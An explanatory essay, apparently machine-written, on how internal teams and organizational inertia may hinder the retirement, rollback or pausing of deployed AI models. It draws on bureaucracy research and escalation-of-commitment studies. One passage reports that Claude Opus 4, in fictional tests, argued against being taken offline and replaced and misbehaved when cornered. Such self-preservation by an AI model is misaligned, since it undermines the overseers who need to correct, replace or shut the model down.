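# Internal constituencies as obstacles to retiring or rolling back deployed AI models

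## What retiring, rolling back or pausing a model involves, and who inside the company is affected

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large AI models and run them on banks of specialized chips. Customers use the models over the internet through a chat application or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A deployed model is one that customers or the developer's own staff use for real work. Developers replace deployed models often, and usually as a matter of routine. Sometimes, though, a model turns out to be faulty or dangerous after release, and the developer has to decide whether to take it out of service early or to stop work on the next one. By then, there are people inside the company whose budget, targets, status or daily work depends on that model. Such a group is called an internal constituency. How far their resistance explains what AI companies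 do is an open question. Answering it requires first distinguishing between retiring, rolling back and pausing a model, which differ a good deal in how much the company gives up.

### The same software under five different decisions

An insurer's software might send each incoming claim to a model and store the summary that comes back. The code specifies the model by name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. That name refers to a snapshot, a fixed and dated version of the model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the snapshot's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds) will not change. The model's behavior can still shift slightly because Anthropic changes the software around it, including its safety classifiers.

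On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its place. The announcement is a deprecation, and the planned end of access is the retirement. As is usual, a successor was already available. An insurer whose software uses Sonnet 4.5 can run it as before until November 30, after which its requests will fail. The insurer therefore has two months to try the successor on old claims, and it may find that the new model words them differently or picks out different facts.

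Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum notice period of 60 days. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialized variants, though preview models may get as little as two weeks. It allows shorter notice where safety or compliance requires it. Despite the six-month promise, its schedule gives GPT-4.1 only three months, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. Retirement is not always final. OpenAI will in some cases provide dedicated capacity so that a customer can keep using a model after the shutdown date, and Anthropic pledged in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

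A rollback replaces a model with an earlier version because the newer one proved faulty. Customers notice it most when their code uses a model name that the provider can redirect to a different version. OpenAI's chat-latest, for example, points to the latest model available to paying ChatGPT users, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records a switch to a new snapshot on November 24, 2026. If the insurer had used that name, its summaries could have changed overnight without any change to its code. If OpenAI had then found a fault and pointed the name back to the previous snapshot, as it effectively did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025, the summaries would have changed again.

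Software engineers routinely roll back changes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers used rollback in 15.2% of the incidents it covered (8.9% for code or software libraries and 6.3% for configuration settings). In most of these incidents, something had visibly broken. A model whose manner or judgment has become worse still answers every request, so staff can disagree about whether anything is wrong, which makes it easier for their interests to influence the decision.

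Withdrawal means removing a model because of a fault or an order, whether or not a substitute exists. The insurer may get no warning before its requests start to fail. On June 12, 2026, for example, the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentator's newsletter essay about it, contrasts that order with what it calls a governed pause, in which a company holds back the release of its next model under a rule it accepted in advance.

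A pause, in its wider sense, is a temporary stop to the training, testing or use of a model. A pause in training delays the next model but doesn't affect the insurer's software. A pause in use has the same effect on the insurer as a withdrawal, except that the developer expects to restore the service. Companies have sometimes promised pauses in advance. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

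### Deployment corrections

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) was an early attempt to set out what a developer can do about a dangerous model already in service. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, published it ten months after ChatGPT's release. The proposal draws on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. It covers only models that the developer keeps behind an interface, because nobody can enforce restrictions on a model once its weights are public.

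They sort the available measures into five categories:

1. User-based restrictions block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list.
2. Access frequency limits cap the number of prompts, outgoing calls, end users or applications.
3. Capability or feature restrictions include filtering dangerous outputs, shortening the text a model can take in at once, and limiting how far it can act on its own.
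4. Use case restrictions bar high-stakes applications, cut off outside tools, or replace the general model with narrower versions.
5. Shutdown runs from pulling the model off the market, through cutting power to the machines that host it, to destroying it. It can also include a ban on putting the model back into service until independent reviewers approve.

A developer can combine these measures. It might keep a hospital connected while cutting off everyone else, or filter one kind of answer and leave the rest alone. This matters for the argument about resistance because a company that declines to shut a model down may still have acted in another way. The list leaves out planned retirement, which doesn't correct a fault. It includes rollback mainly as a fallback, with ordinary users returning to the previous model while engineers repair the current one. But O'Brien and colleagues note that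 the developer may also have to pull earlier versions if it cannot tell whether they share the fault.

O'Brien and colleagues list three kinds of harm to a company that removes a model. Its reputation suffers when the removal breaks other firms' applications. It loses profit during the outage, and more if customers move to a competitor and stay there. It may also face legal claims if its contracts do not clearly reserve the right to withdraw the model. Competition makes these harms worse, because a cautious company bears them while a less cautious one gains its customers. O'Brien and colleagues expected the problem to grow as more users, and more sensitive uses, came to depend on each model. They pointed out that Microsoft had pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before much could depend on either. Two products withdrawn so early are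 weak evidence about a model that thousands of businesses have built into their software, so the expectation was a reasonable forecast more than a finding.

Some of these tools have since become ordinary product features. *Beyond Training* (2026) looks for documented procedures to slow access, suspend a customer, deprecate a version on a schedule and, in a catastrophe, shut down the platform. It finds that four vendors offer them in part. The technical means therefore exist, at least partly, and the harder question is whether a company will use them.

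O'Brien and colleagues treat the company as one actor, discussing the costs as harms to "the AI company", which weighs them and decides. They mention product teams, business operations, safety engineers and senior executives as participants in the response, who need a clear owner to coordinate them. They don't address whether these people would want the same response, and when they foresee stronger pressure against corrections, they expect it to come from outside the company, from customers, shareholders and possibly regulators. This simplification is fair in a guide to emergency procedure, but it is inadequate for explaining a company's behavior, because the costs fall unevenly on the people inside it. Profit lost during an outage hurts the sales staff's quarterly results, while the engineers who had been asking for the model's removal may be relieved.

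### The groups inside

Research on AI projects in general gives some reason to expect such divisions. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organizations abandon AI systems or never build them, cites a finding by Rakova and colleagues of "misalignment between individual and team incentives and org-level mission statements". It also cites an argument by Marwaha and colleagues that an AI project needs both an internal champion and an executive sponsor. If that argument is right, every model that reaches customers has at least two people whose standing is tied to it. However, none of this work examines the removal of a leading commercial model.

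Companies seldom publish their teams' targets, so the entries below are mostly inferences from what each group does. A particular company may well differ.

| Group | Retirement, successor ready | Rollback | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and growth teams | Lose some users attached to the old model; gain a simpler product and an audience for the new one | Lose new features and any rise in use that came with them | Lose the next launch; if use stops, lose users to competitors |
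| Enterprise sales | Must move customers, some of them in mid-contract, but keep the account | Must explain an unrequested change; may save an account that the fault endangered | Have nothing new to sell if training stops; cannot deliver what they sold if use stops |
| Developer platform | Has fewer models to maintain, after a spell of migrations and complaints | Returns to a version it knows; puts customers through a second abrupt change | Notices little if training stops; faces failed requests everywhere if use stops |
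| Capacity planning | Gains chips | Must hold chips ready for the old version | Pays for idle chips, unless engineers can move them to other work |
| Researchers who use the model | Lose a tool and a baseline for comparison | Lose the newer model's abilities | Lose experiments, and their everyday tool if internal use stops |
| Safety staff | Have fewer models to watch; lose an older one to study | See a known fault removed | Gain time for safeguards; lose their own experiments if testing stops too |
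| Employees who hold shares | Have little at stake | Lose little if the repair is quick | See expected growth delayed; may avoid a costlier disaster |

The best evidence concerns capacity planners, the people who decide what each chip is used for. According to Anthropic's 2025 commitments, the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with the number of models. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones, which makes capacity planners a constituency in favor of retirement. A pause is different, because most of the company's computing bills presumably fall due whether or not the chips are busy. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz,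 2026) put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Even so, a short pause in training might suit this group, because chips are scarce. IT Brief New Zealand cited figures showing that Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to April 8, 2026, while customers expect 99.99% from established cloud providers. It also cited a Bank of America forecast that demand for computing will exceed supply through 2029. A planner who could move chips out of training could use them to serve paying customers.

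How a retirement affects sales staff depends largely on what the customer bought. Anthropic's existing agreements for priority service run for one to twelve months and name a specific model version. If the company retired that version during the term, someone in sales would have to sort out the contract. Under Anthropic's newer enterprise billing, according to IT Brief New Zealand, the customer commits in advance and pays separately for usage. Insofar as that commitment is to Anthropic's models in general, the seller loses nothing if the customer moves to a successor, but loses a great deal if there is no model to move to.

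The platform team, which maintains the API and its documentation, has its own reasons to want old models retired. In a *Deprecation notice* emailed to developers in 2026, OpenAI said it aimed to improve reliability and simplify the choice of model. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's schedule listed 34 entries for shutdown between December 1 and the following April 1, so any resistance inside the company to retiring models had not kept those entries off the schedule.

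Researchers and safety staff have less money at stake and more mixed interests. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement takes models away from ongoing and comparative studies, though this presumably affects its own staff less than outsiders, since the company keeps the weights. It also names a safety risk specific to AI. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude Opus 4 model argued against being taken offline and replaced, and misbehaved in worrying ways when the scenario left it no other recourse. A safety researcher could reasonably cite that result as a reason to retire models carefully, but it is a much weaker reason to keep a model in service that harms people.

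All the other groups include employees who hold shares, and the sums are large. According to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, a share-trading firm's account of a Wall Street Journal report, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025, and roughly 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Longport's *Pre-IPO Cash-Out* describes a further sale of about $7 billion in 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. In *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, Lichtenberg (2026) calculated that each co-founder holds a stake worth about $14 billion. The co-founders have promised to give most of it away, which weakens the motive of personal enrichment, but a founder who plans to donate the money still has a reason to care about the share price.

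Staff may have voting power as well as a financial stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a special class of stock for employees other than the founders, which carries votes on certain limited matters but no claim on profits. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of financially disinterested trustees that generally elects most of the board. This formal power over who governs the company does not show how employees would use it if the trustees favored a pause, and some employees joined because they worry about the dangers of AI.

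The same people can therefore push for one kind of removal and against another. A product team about to launch a new model wants the old one retired, because the old one takes up chips and splits the audience. The same team has strong reason to oppose a pause in training, which would take away its launch. It is attached to the product line and hardly at all to the particular model. Even dozens of smooth retirements are thus poor evidence that a company could stop when stopping would hurt its interests. Opposition to a pause is also poor evidence that anyone is attached to an old model.

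Four explanations of why organizations keep flawed products in service lead to different expectations about removing a model. Structural inertia is the tendency of an organization to change its main features more slowly than its surroundings change. It predicts that any removal, including planned retirement, gets harder the longer a model has been in service and the more routines depend on it. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it earlier. It predicts that the executives who approved a release will defend it longest and that newcomers will drop it sooner. A third explanation is that staff miss warnings, either because they overlook a fault or because they come to accept it as ordinary while no disaster follows (the normalization of deviance). In that case nobody has to resist removal, and it should come quickly once the people in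 charge see the danger. Resource dependence theory holds that organizations act as those who supply their money and other essentials require. It predicts easy retirement where a successor keeps the revenue and frees chips, and reluctance where removal would cut off income with nothing to replace it.

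## The view that established units resist closure

Structural inertia can keep a faulty product in service even when nobody in the company is greedy, proud or careless. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave the idea its standard form in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). They worked in organizational ecology, which studies whole populations of organizations, such as all of a country's newspapers, and they wanted to explain why new ways of organizing work usually arrive with new organizations while old ones carry on much as before. Their argument is about whole organizations. The main sources on people who defend a particular unit inside one are the economist Anthony Downs, who wrote in the 1960s about bureaucracy, and the political scientist Eugene Bardach, who wrote in the 1970s about ending policies.

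### Why reliable organizations change slowly

Hannan and Freeman argued that customers, investors and prospective employees may value an organization's reliability above its efficiency. An informal group of skilled people could often do a job more cheaply or more cleverly than an established firm, but customers go to the firm because it will deliver work of about the same quality next month, and on time. All three groups also want accountability, meaning that the organization can document how it used its resources and reconstruct the decisions behind a given result. Organizations that lack these qualities lose support and are more likely to fail.

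An organization can be reliable and accountable only if its roles, rules and lines of authority stay the same from day to day, whoever is on shift. Organizations achieve this largely through routines, which staff follow without having to decide each time what to do. But whatever makes a structure easy to reproduce also makes it hard to change. If a hundred people coordinate by each doing what the others expect, nobody can change the procedure without disrupting the rest. Hannan and Freeman concluded that selection favors organizations with high inertia, because inertia is a by-product of the reliability and accountability that help organizations survive.

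*The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2004) later turned this into a set of theorems, including one that the median level of inertia in a closed population of organizations rises over time. In the model, selection favors inertia more strongly when an organization's parts depend on one another in intricate ways, and when its members cannot easily see how those parts connect.

Some features of an organization are harder to change than others, and Hannan and Freeman singled out four as its core. The mission is the set of publicly stated goals on which the organization bases its claim to support. Authority covers who may give orders and on what terms members take part. Core technology is how the organization does its main work, including the equipment it has paid for and the skills of its staff. Marketing strategy is the kinds of customers it aims at and how it draws resources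 from them. Most other features are peripheral, including the number and size of departments and the layers of management between them. A university would change its core if it stopped teaching undergraduates, but not if it merged two departments.

Core changes are dangerous while they are under way. Staff have dropped the old routines but have not yet mastered the new ones, so reliability falls, and for a time the organization is as exposed to failure as a newly founded one. Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002) argue in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* that more significant changes raise the risk of failure more, and that the risk keeps rising for as long as the reorganization lasts. A reorganization can take a long time because a change in one unit can force changes in others, which then force further changes.

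Age and size both add to inertia. An organization takes time to settle its routines and its understandings with suppliers, customers and regulators, so in the 1984 theory older organizations change less easily and fail less often. Small firms are more likely to attempt a major change, but they are also more likely to fail during it because they have fewer resources to sustain them through the disruption.

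An organization's inertia is relative to how fast its surroundings change. A company that takes two years to replace its main product might count as fast in shipbuilding but very slow in consumer software.

Hannan and Freeman's earlier article, *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), deals more directly with conflict inside the organization and comes closer to the idea of an internal constituency. If the budget is fixed, a reorganization takes resources from some subunits and gives them to others, and those that stand to lose will resist. The organization as a whole benefits only later, while the trouble starts at once. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, quote Hannan and Freeman's conclusion that this early trouble is often enough to make leaders give up the plan.

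### How a unit acquires defenders

In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) assumed that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time and sorted them by what they want. Climbers want more power, income and prestige. Conservers want to keep what they have, so they oppose change in general. Other officials combine self-interest with loyalty. Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy or idea, advocates to a wider set of policies or a whole organization, and statesmen to the nation or society.

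A zealot and a conserver in the same team would both defend its product, though for different reasons. Advocates are harder to predict. Downs described them as impartial about proposals within the organization they are loyal to, but highly partisan in its conflicts with outsiders. If he was right, an executive devoted to the company as a whole might agree to drop one of its products, but would fight a regulator who demanded it.

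A unit's survival also depends on people outside it. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the book that grew out of this theory, Downs argued that a bureau survives only while it can show some influential group that its services are worth having. Herbert Simon and his colleagues had similarly written in 1950 that each agency seeks support from legislators, its clients and other interested groups. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, explain how Downs and the political scientist Theodore Lowi turned this into a prediction. An agency's risk of closure should be highest just after its creation, then fall steadily as its ties to its clients strengthen.

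*A Critical Review of Classic Comparative Bureaucracy Literature* (Campbell, 2013) summarizes Downs's view that as a bureau ages, it becomes more efficient and writes more rules, while its officials shift their attention from carrying out its functions to ensuring its survival. Downs argued that inertia is a rational response to most suggestions for change, because changing the habits of a large organization takes so many resources. He also compared bureaus to politicians, of whom "few die and none retire", because he thought that bureaus rarely come to an end once established.

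Downs's theory covers bureaus, which he defined as organizations whose main output is not something that customers pay for in a market. General Motors was therefore not a bureau, although the public relations department of its Chevrolet division could be one. In an AI company, a team that runs a paid API has revenue figures to show whether customers want its product. A team that builds internal tools or tests models for safety has no such figures, so it relies more on its reputation and on allies elsewhere in the company to justify its budget. Downs's theory therefore applies better to a model that the developer's own staff use than to one that the developer sells. Even for a model that is sold, high sales are no evidence that it is safe.

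Bardach, in *Policy Termination as a Political Process* (1976), explained why governments seldom end a policy and find it hard when they try. The few people who stand to lose a good deal are organized, while the gains are spread among many scattered people, each of whom gains too little to make a fight worthwhile. A town that loses a federal office will send a delegation to Washington, but taxpayers elsewhere are unlikely to notice the saving. DeLeon, in *A theory of termination in the policy process* (1977), added an emotional obstacle, people's distaste for closing an institution. He thought agencies needed internal incentives to make closure an acceptable option.

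Reformers can sometimes buy off opponents of a closure, but this is expensive. Carpenter and Lewis, citing Bardach and others, list the costs of placating an agency's constituents, paying severance, helping staff relocate and funding the favorite projects of politicians whose votes are needed. Closing an agency may therefore cost more than keeping it, at least for a while. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in 1996, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that doing so would save little in the long run and raise costs in the short run. She was defending her own department, but her argument had merit because most of its programs would have continued under another name.

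Bardach's argument leads to opposite conclusions about different removals of an AI model. When a developer retires an old model to free chips for a new one, the gainers are a small, organized group, the capacity planners and the team waiting to launch the successor. The losers are mostly customers who have some rewriting to do. When the developer withdraws a popular model because it harms a small share of users, the losers are the organized group. The product team and sales staff know exactly what they stand to lose, while the people who would be spared harm are scattered among millions of users, and many cannot know that they would benefit.

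### How often government agencies close

The claim that established units hardly ever close can be tested, because the US government publishes a manual that lists its agencies, with an appendix of those it has ended. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first well-known count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He found that 148 of the 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that newer agencies ended far more often. Of the 426 that the government set up between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the close of the period. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure printed in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

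Two later studies examined narrower groups of organizations. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, followed those that Franklin Roosevelt's administration created in its first term to fight the Depression. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) covered independent agencies, which are outside the cabinet departments.

| Study | Agencies counted | Followed until | Ended |
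|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923 | 1973 | 27 (15%) |
| Lewis | 426 founded from 1946 to 1997 | 1997 | 251 (59%) |
| Boin and colleagues, New Deal | 63 founded from 1933 to 1936 | 2007 | 47 (75%) |
| Boin and colleagues, independent agencies | 142 listed between 1935 and 2011 | 2011 | 74 (52%) |

Kaufman and Lewis differ more in their annual closure rates than in their overall percentages, because Kaufman followed his agencies for 50 years and Lewis followed his for about 15 on average. Lewis counted 251 closures over 6,477 agency-years, or nearly 4% a year, while Kaufman's 27 closures come to about 0.3% a year.

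Much of the difference between Kaufman's and Lewis's results comes from how they chose agencies. Kaufman started with agencies that existed in 1923, so he left out every agency that had already failed. He then compared 1923 with 1973, so he also missed those that began and ended in between. Lewis adds that Kaufman looked only inside the executive departments, where agencies may be safer. Many of Kaufman's agencies performed basic functions of the state that no government was likely to give up. Boin and colleagues quote Kaufman's own admission that the selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". Lewis followed each agency from its founding and included some that the government meant to be temporary from the start, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation. Leaving out the temporary ones did not change his main findings on the causes of closure.

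Kaufman's figures are therefore a guide to the survival of established agencies, and Lewis's to the survival of new ones. The two are compatible. Hannan and Freeman expected death rates to fall with age, so a high death rate among young agencies is consistent with their theory, though it counts against the claim that an agency is safe once it exists.

The totals also depend on what counts as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and function changed while its staff and some of its work carried on. In 1995 Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines along with its personnel and most of its functions. It also ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey. Both count as closures, although only the first resembles taking a product away from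 its users. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it gave the remaining work to a new board inside the Department of Transportation. Lewis himself thinks the functions usually move to another agency. His 59% is therefore the share of organizations that lost their identity, and the share of government activities that stopped must be much smaller.

Likewise, an AI company that retires a model and moves its customers to a successor has ended the model but kept its function. Such retirements, however many there are, resemble the case of the National Biological Service more than that of the Bureau of Mines.

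### What made closure more likely

Carpenter and Lewis used the agencies Lewis had studied to estimate the hazard rate, which is the probability that an agency will close in a given year if it has lasted until then. The rate rose to a peak at about five years and then declined. This contradicts Downs, whose view implies that the rate is highest at the start and falls from there.

Their explanation is that politicians have to learn about an agency before they can decide to end it. A politician who sets one up does not know how competent or loyal it will be, and learns mainly from its failures, which are rare. Because closing the agency is expensive and practically irreversible, the politician does better to wait for more information, and acts only when the likely gain from a replacement outweighs the cost of closure and the value of waiting. Very young agencies survive because nobody knows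 enough yet to condemn them. The explanation also fits a second finding that would otherwise look odd. Agencies were less likely to close when the budget deficit was high, which makes sense if closure costs money up front and a government short of money puts it off.

That second finding applies poorly to AI models. Retiring a model frees chips almost at once, so a shortage of computing power gives a developer more reason to retire old models, which is the opposite of the effect found. The argument about learning applies better. A fault in a new model may show up only in scattered incidents, and executives could delay for weeks simply because they are unsure what they are seeing.

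An agency's size made little difference to its chance of closing. Lewis expected large agencies to be harder to close, and measured size roughly by whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget. The estimated effect was small and mostly indistinguishable from zero, and using actual budgets gave a similar result. Legal origin mattered far more. Agencies founded by statute were about half as likely to close in a given year as those founded by executive action, because a president can undo an executive action without Congress.

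An agency's risk of termination also rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. The risk was roughly twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress as when the parties shared power. Lewis reasons that an agency's supporters are more likely to control one branch of a divided government, which can be enough to protect it. An AI company has no equivalent of divided government, and its chief executive can usually close a unit without anyone else's agreement. Lewis's findings therefore suggest that closure should be easier at an AI company than in government, but only if the person with the authority wants it.

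The New Deal agencies only partly fit this account. Boin and colleagues found that 83% of the agencies that closed did so while Democrats, who had created them, controlled both the presidency and Congress. More than half of the 63 lasted 12 years or less and never operated under a Republican president or Congress. Closure evidently does not require hostile politicians newly in power. Many agencies dealt with an emergency that passed, and the eight relief organizations lasted about eight years on average, against 31 for the others. Yet 20 of the 63 lasted at least 50 years, which fits the idea that agencies that survive the dangerous early period become durable.

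Boin and colleagues' study of independent agencies is the most direct test of Hannan and Freeman's claim about core change. They treated the purposes listed in each agency's entry in the government manual as its mission, and recorded every purpose that an agency added or dropped. Of the 142 agencies, 42 never changed their mission and 13 changed it at least 20 times. Agencies that changed it in the year or two before new legislation affecting them, apparently on their own initiative, ran a higher risk of closure, which is consistent with the theory. But keeping the same mission did not significantly reduce the risk. Agencies did best when they changed their mission in response to what the legislature had done.

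This is partial support at best. A new phrase in a manual entry may reflect much less than a real change of mission. An agency might also rewrite its purposes because it is already in trouble, and the trouble would then explain the closure. Still, the result counts against the stronger claim that refusing to change is the safest course.

These studies record closures, but nobody has a matching list of failed attempts to close an agency. A low closure rate could therefore mean that defenders are strong, or only that the agencies are useful and nobody wants them gone. A high rate could occur even where resistance is fierce, if it often fails. The Bureau of Mines survived for 22 years after a rival agency for mine safety was created in 1973. When a new Republican majority cut off its funding in 1995, it closed within three months, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. The same majority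 failed to close the Geological Survey, and Republican efforts to abolish the Departments of Commerce, Education and Energy also failed. Established units can hold out for a long time, but the studies do not measure how often they do so against a serious attempt to close them.

### What the theory predicts for AI models

The theory of inertia is about organizations and the bureaucracy literature is mostly about agencies, so applying either to a model takes some care, because a model has no staff or budget of its own. The nearest equivalent to an established unit is the team and product line around the model, which usually outlast any particular snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, is scheduled for retirement only about 14 months after the date in its name. A government agency of that age would have barely begun to gather defenders. ChatGPT has had much longer to gather them, having opened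 to the public in November 2022, although the models behind it have changed many times.

Replacing one snapshot with another is usually a peripheral change, because the company keeps its mission, chain of authority, method of building models and customers. The theory predicts that such replacements will be frequent and that few people inside the company will fight them. It also helps to explain why developers attach so much procedure to them. Customers value reliability, and a model that changes without warning is unreliable even if the new version is better. Frozen snapshots, dated names and months of notice let customers keep their own routines consistent. Most of the inertia in a routine retirement therefore lies with customers, such as the insurer whose software was built around one version, and the developer has to accommodate them.

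Withdrawing a flagship model is closer to a core change, though how close depends on what the company has left. If the previous version can take over, customers keep roughly the same service, and the change may still be peripheral. If there is no substitute, the company can no longer serve the customers its marketing strategy is built around. If the fault comes from a training method that all its models share, the core technology is in question too. In that case, the theory predicts that the company will delay, prefer filters and other partial measures that leave the core alone, and be in more danger the longer the disruption lasts. Some of the reluctance would be reasonable, since customers who depend on the model have good reason to want it kept running.

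A long pause in training would disrupt even more, because it would idle equipment and skills that the company assembled solely for training. Anthropic's hundreds of billions of dollars in future leases are the kind of commitment Hannan and Freeman meant when they listed sunk costs among the sources of inertia. The mission is less clearly an obstacle. A developer that has publicly promised to build AI safely can present a pause as faithful to its mission, and staff who joined for that reason may agree. This would be harder for a developer that has mainly promised to build the most capable systems.

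The theory is least helpful for companies like OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. Both are young, so they should change easily, but they have also grown very large in a few years. Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to increase with size, while Downs thought that organizations grow more conservative with age unless they are growing or replacing staff very rapidly. Neither theory predicts which effect would be stronger in such a company. Slow action could be attributed to its size and quick action to its youth, so the theory can fit almost any result unless someone decides in advance how much each factor counts.

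Its claim about relative speed is more useful. AI developers replace their products faster than most industries do, so by that standard they are hardly inert. But a deployed model with millions of users can repeat the same harmful mistake many thousands of times in a day. A company that took two weeks to investigate, consult its product and legal teams and restore the old version would be quick by corporate standards, but slow compared with the spread of the harm.

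Inertia can also make removing a model easier, however, because people tend to keep doing whatever they do routinely. Software engineers routinely roll back broken code, and a team that did the same with models could remove one without a special decision to depart from normal practice. The case for expecting resistance is strongest where a company has never removed a model without a substitute, because its staff would have to invent the procedure while customers waited.

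## The view that decision makers defend products they approved

Escalation of commitment depends on particular people, unlike structural inertia. The routines built around a product would slow its removal even if everyone who launched it left the company. A manager escalates because dropping the product would mean admitting that he was wrong to choose it, and a replacement who had no part in that choice would not have this reason to keep it. The natural test for escalation is therefore to change who decides and keep everything else the same. Barry Staw, an organizational psychologist, ran a version of that test in 1976.

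### Staw's experiment and the attempts to repeat it

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw reported an experiment with 240 business students. Each played an executive at a fictitious company whose earnings were falling. The company had $10 million of extra research money for one of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, and the students saw ten years of sales and earnings for both. The case then jumped ahead five years. The company had another $20 million, and this time the students could split it between the divisions however they liked.

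Half the participants had made the first choice themselves, and the other half read that someone else had made it. Some in each half learned that the funded division had recovered while the other declined. The rest learned the opposite. The table shows the average amount, out of $20 million, that each group then gave to the division funded first.

| | Division had done well | Division had done badly |
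|---|---|---|
| Student made the first choice | $9.2 million | $13.0 million |
| Someone else made it | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

Three of the groups gave the division a little less than half the money. The students who had chosen it themselves and seen it fail gave it about two thirds. Staw concluded that these students were trying to justify their original decision.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's result. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, adapted Staw's original case materials, changing the subject from research spending to advertising or product design. They had all 365 students take the role of someone who had made the first choice, where the effect should be strongest. Across seven comparisons, students who heard bad news reinvested an average of 54.1% in their original division, while the average for those who heard good news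 works out at 55.2%. Some groups had fewer than 15 people, so any one comparison could easily have missed an effect, but in five of the seven, students who heard bad news reinvested less than those who heard good news. Armstrong and colleagues also cite an earlier replication of Staw's key condition by Singer and Singer, in which 96 people reinvested only 46%.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) translated Staw's case into Polish and analyzed the answers of 365 people, a sample 50% larger than Staw's. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, and it made no detectable difference whether they had made the first choice themselves (p = 0.83). However, they were not asked to explain that choice in writing, as Staw's students were. The researchers dropped this step for methodological reasons, but writing out a justification may be part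 of what commits people to a choice.

Some of the evidence is at least partly positive. Białek and his co-authors list a successful experiment with simulated management decisions, and another in which German participants escalated but Chinese participants did not. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's online catalog of replications, adds a 2022 attempt with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose authors registered their plans in advance, reports partial support for Staw.

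Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support the theory more strongly. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 35 years of research on the causes of escalation and found that responsibility for the first decision was among the factors associated with more escalation. But journals have tended to prefer positive results, so a meta-analysis may miss unpublished studies and overstate the effect. The effect is probably real in some settings, but smaller and less dependable than Staw's figures suggest. It should not be the only basis for explaining how AI companies behave.

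### Waiting for evidence

Even people who persist may have good reasons. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Staw's students could not work out which division would earn more from an additional dollar. The students with nothing to defend split the money almost evenly between a recovering division and a failing one, so the case evidently gave them little reason to prefer either. Research spending can also take years to pay off, so a manager who ignores early losses on it may simply be patient.

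A little algebra helps to separate patience from self-justification. Suppose a product has a probability *p* of being harmful and, if it is, will do harm worth *H* over the next month. Suppose also that one more month will settle the question, and that removing a harmless product would waste an amount *L*. Waiting then costs *pH* on average, and immediate removal costs (1 − *p*)*L*. Waiting is the better choice when

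*pH* < (1 − *p*)*L*.

If the chance of harm (*p*) is 20%, waiting makes sense as long as a month of harm (*H*) would be less than four times as bad as a mistaken removal (*L*). Someone who approved the product also weighs the embarrassment (*E*) of reversing that decision, and will wait whenever *pH* < (1 − *p*)*L* + *E*. They may even convince themselves that *p* is lower than it is. Only *E* and the distorted *p* count as escalation, and an outsider usually cannot observe either.

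For an AI model, *L* depends on the kind of removal. A developer that rolls back to the previous snapshot can restore the newer one within days if the suspicion proves wrong, so it gains little by waiting. Withdrawing a model that has no substitute could cost far more, and a careful executive with no pride at stake might hesitate. *H* is a problem in both cases, because most of the harm may fall on users and never appear in the company's accounts.

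### Does a new decision maker help?

Giving the decision to somebody else would be the remedy if embarrassment were the main problem, but Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, doubted that this would be enough. They had managers decide whether to launch a new product and later, after bad news, whether to keep it. They distinguished three reasons a manager might wrongly keep the product. He might understand the bad news but keep the product because he was publicly tied to the launch. His involvement in the launch might lead him to misread the news. Or he might misread it because he had thought well of the product from the start, whoever launched it.

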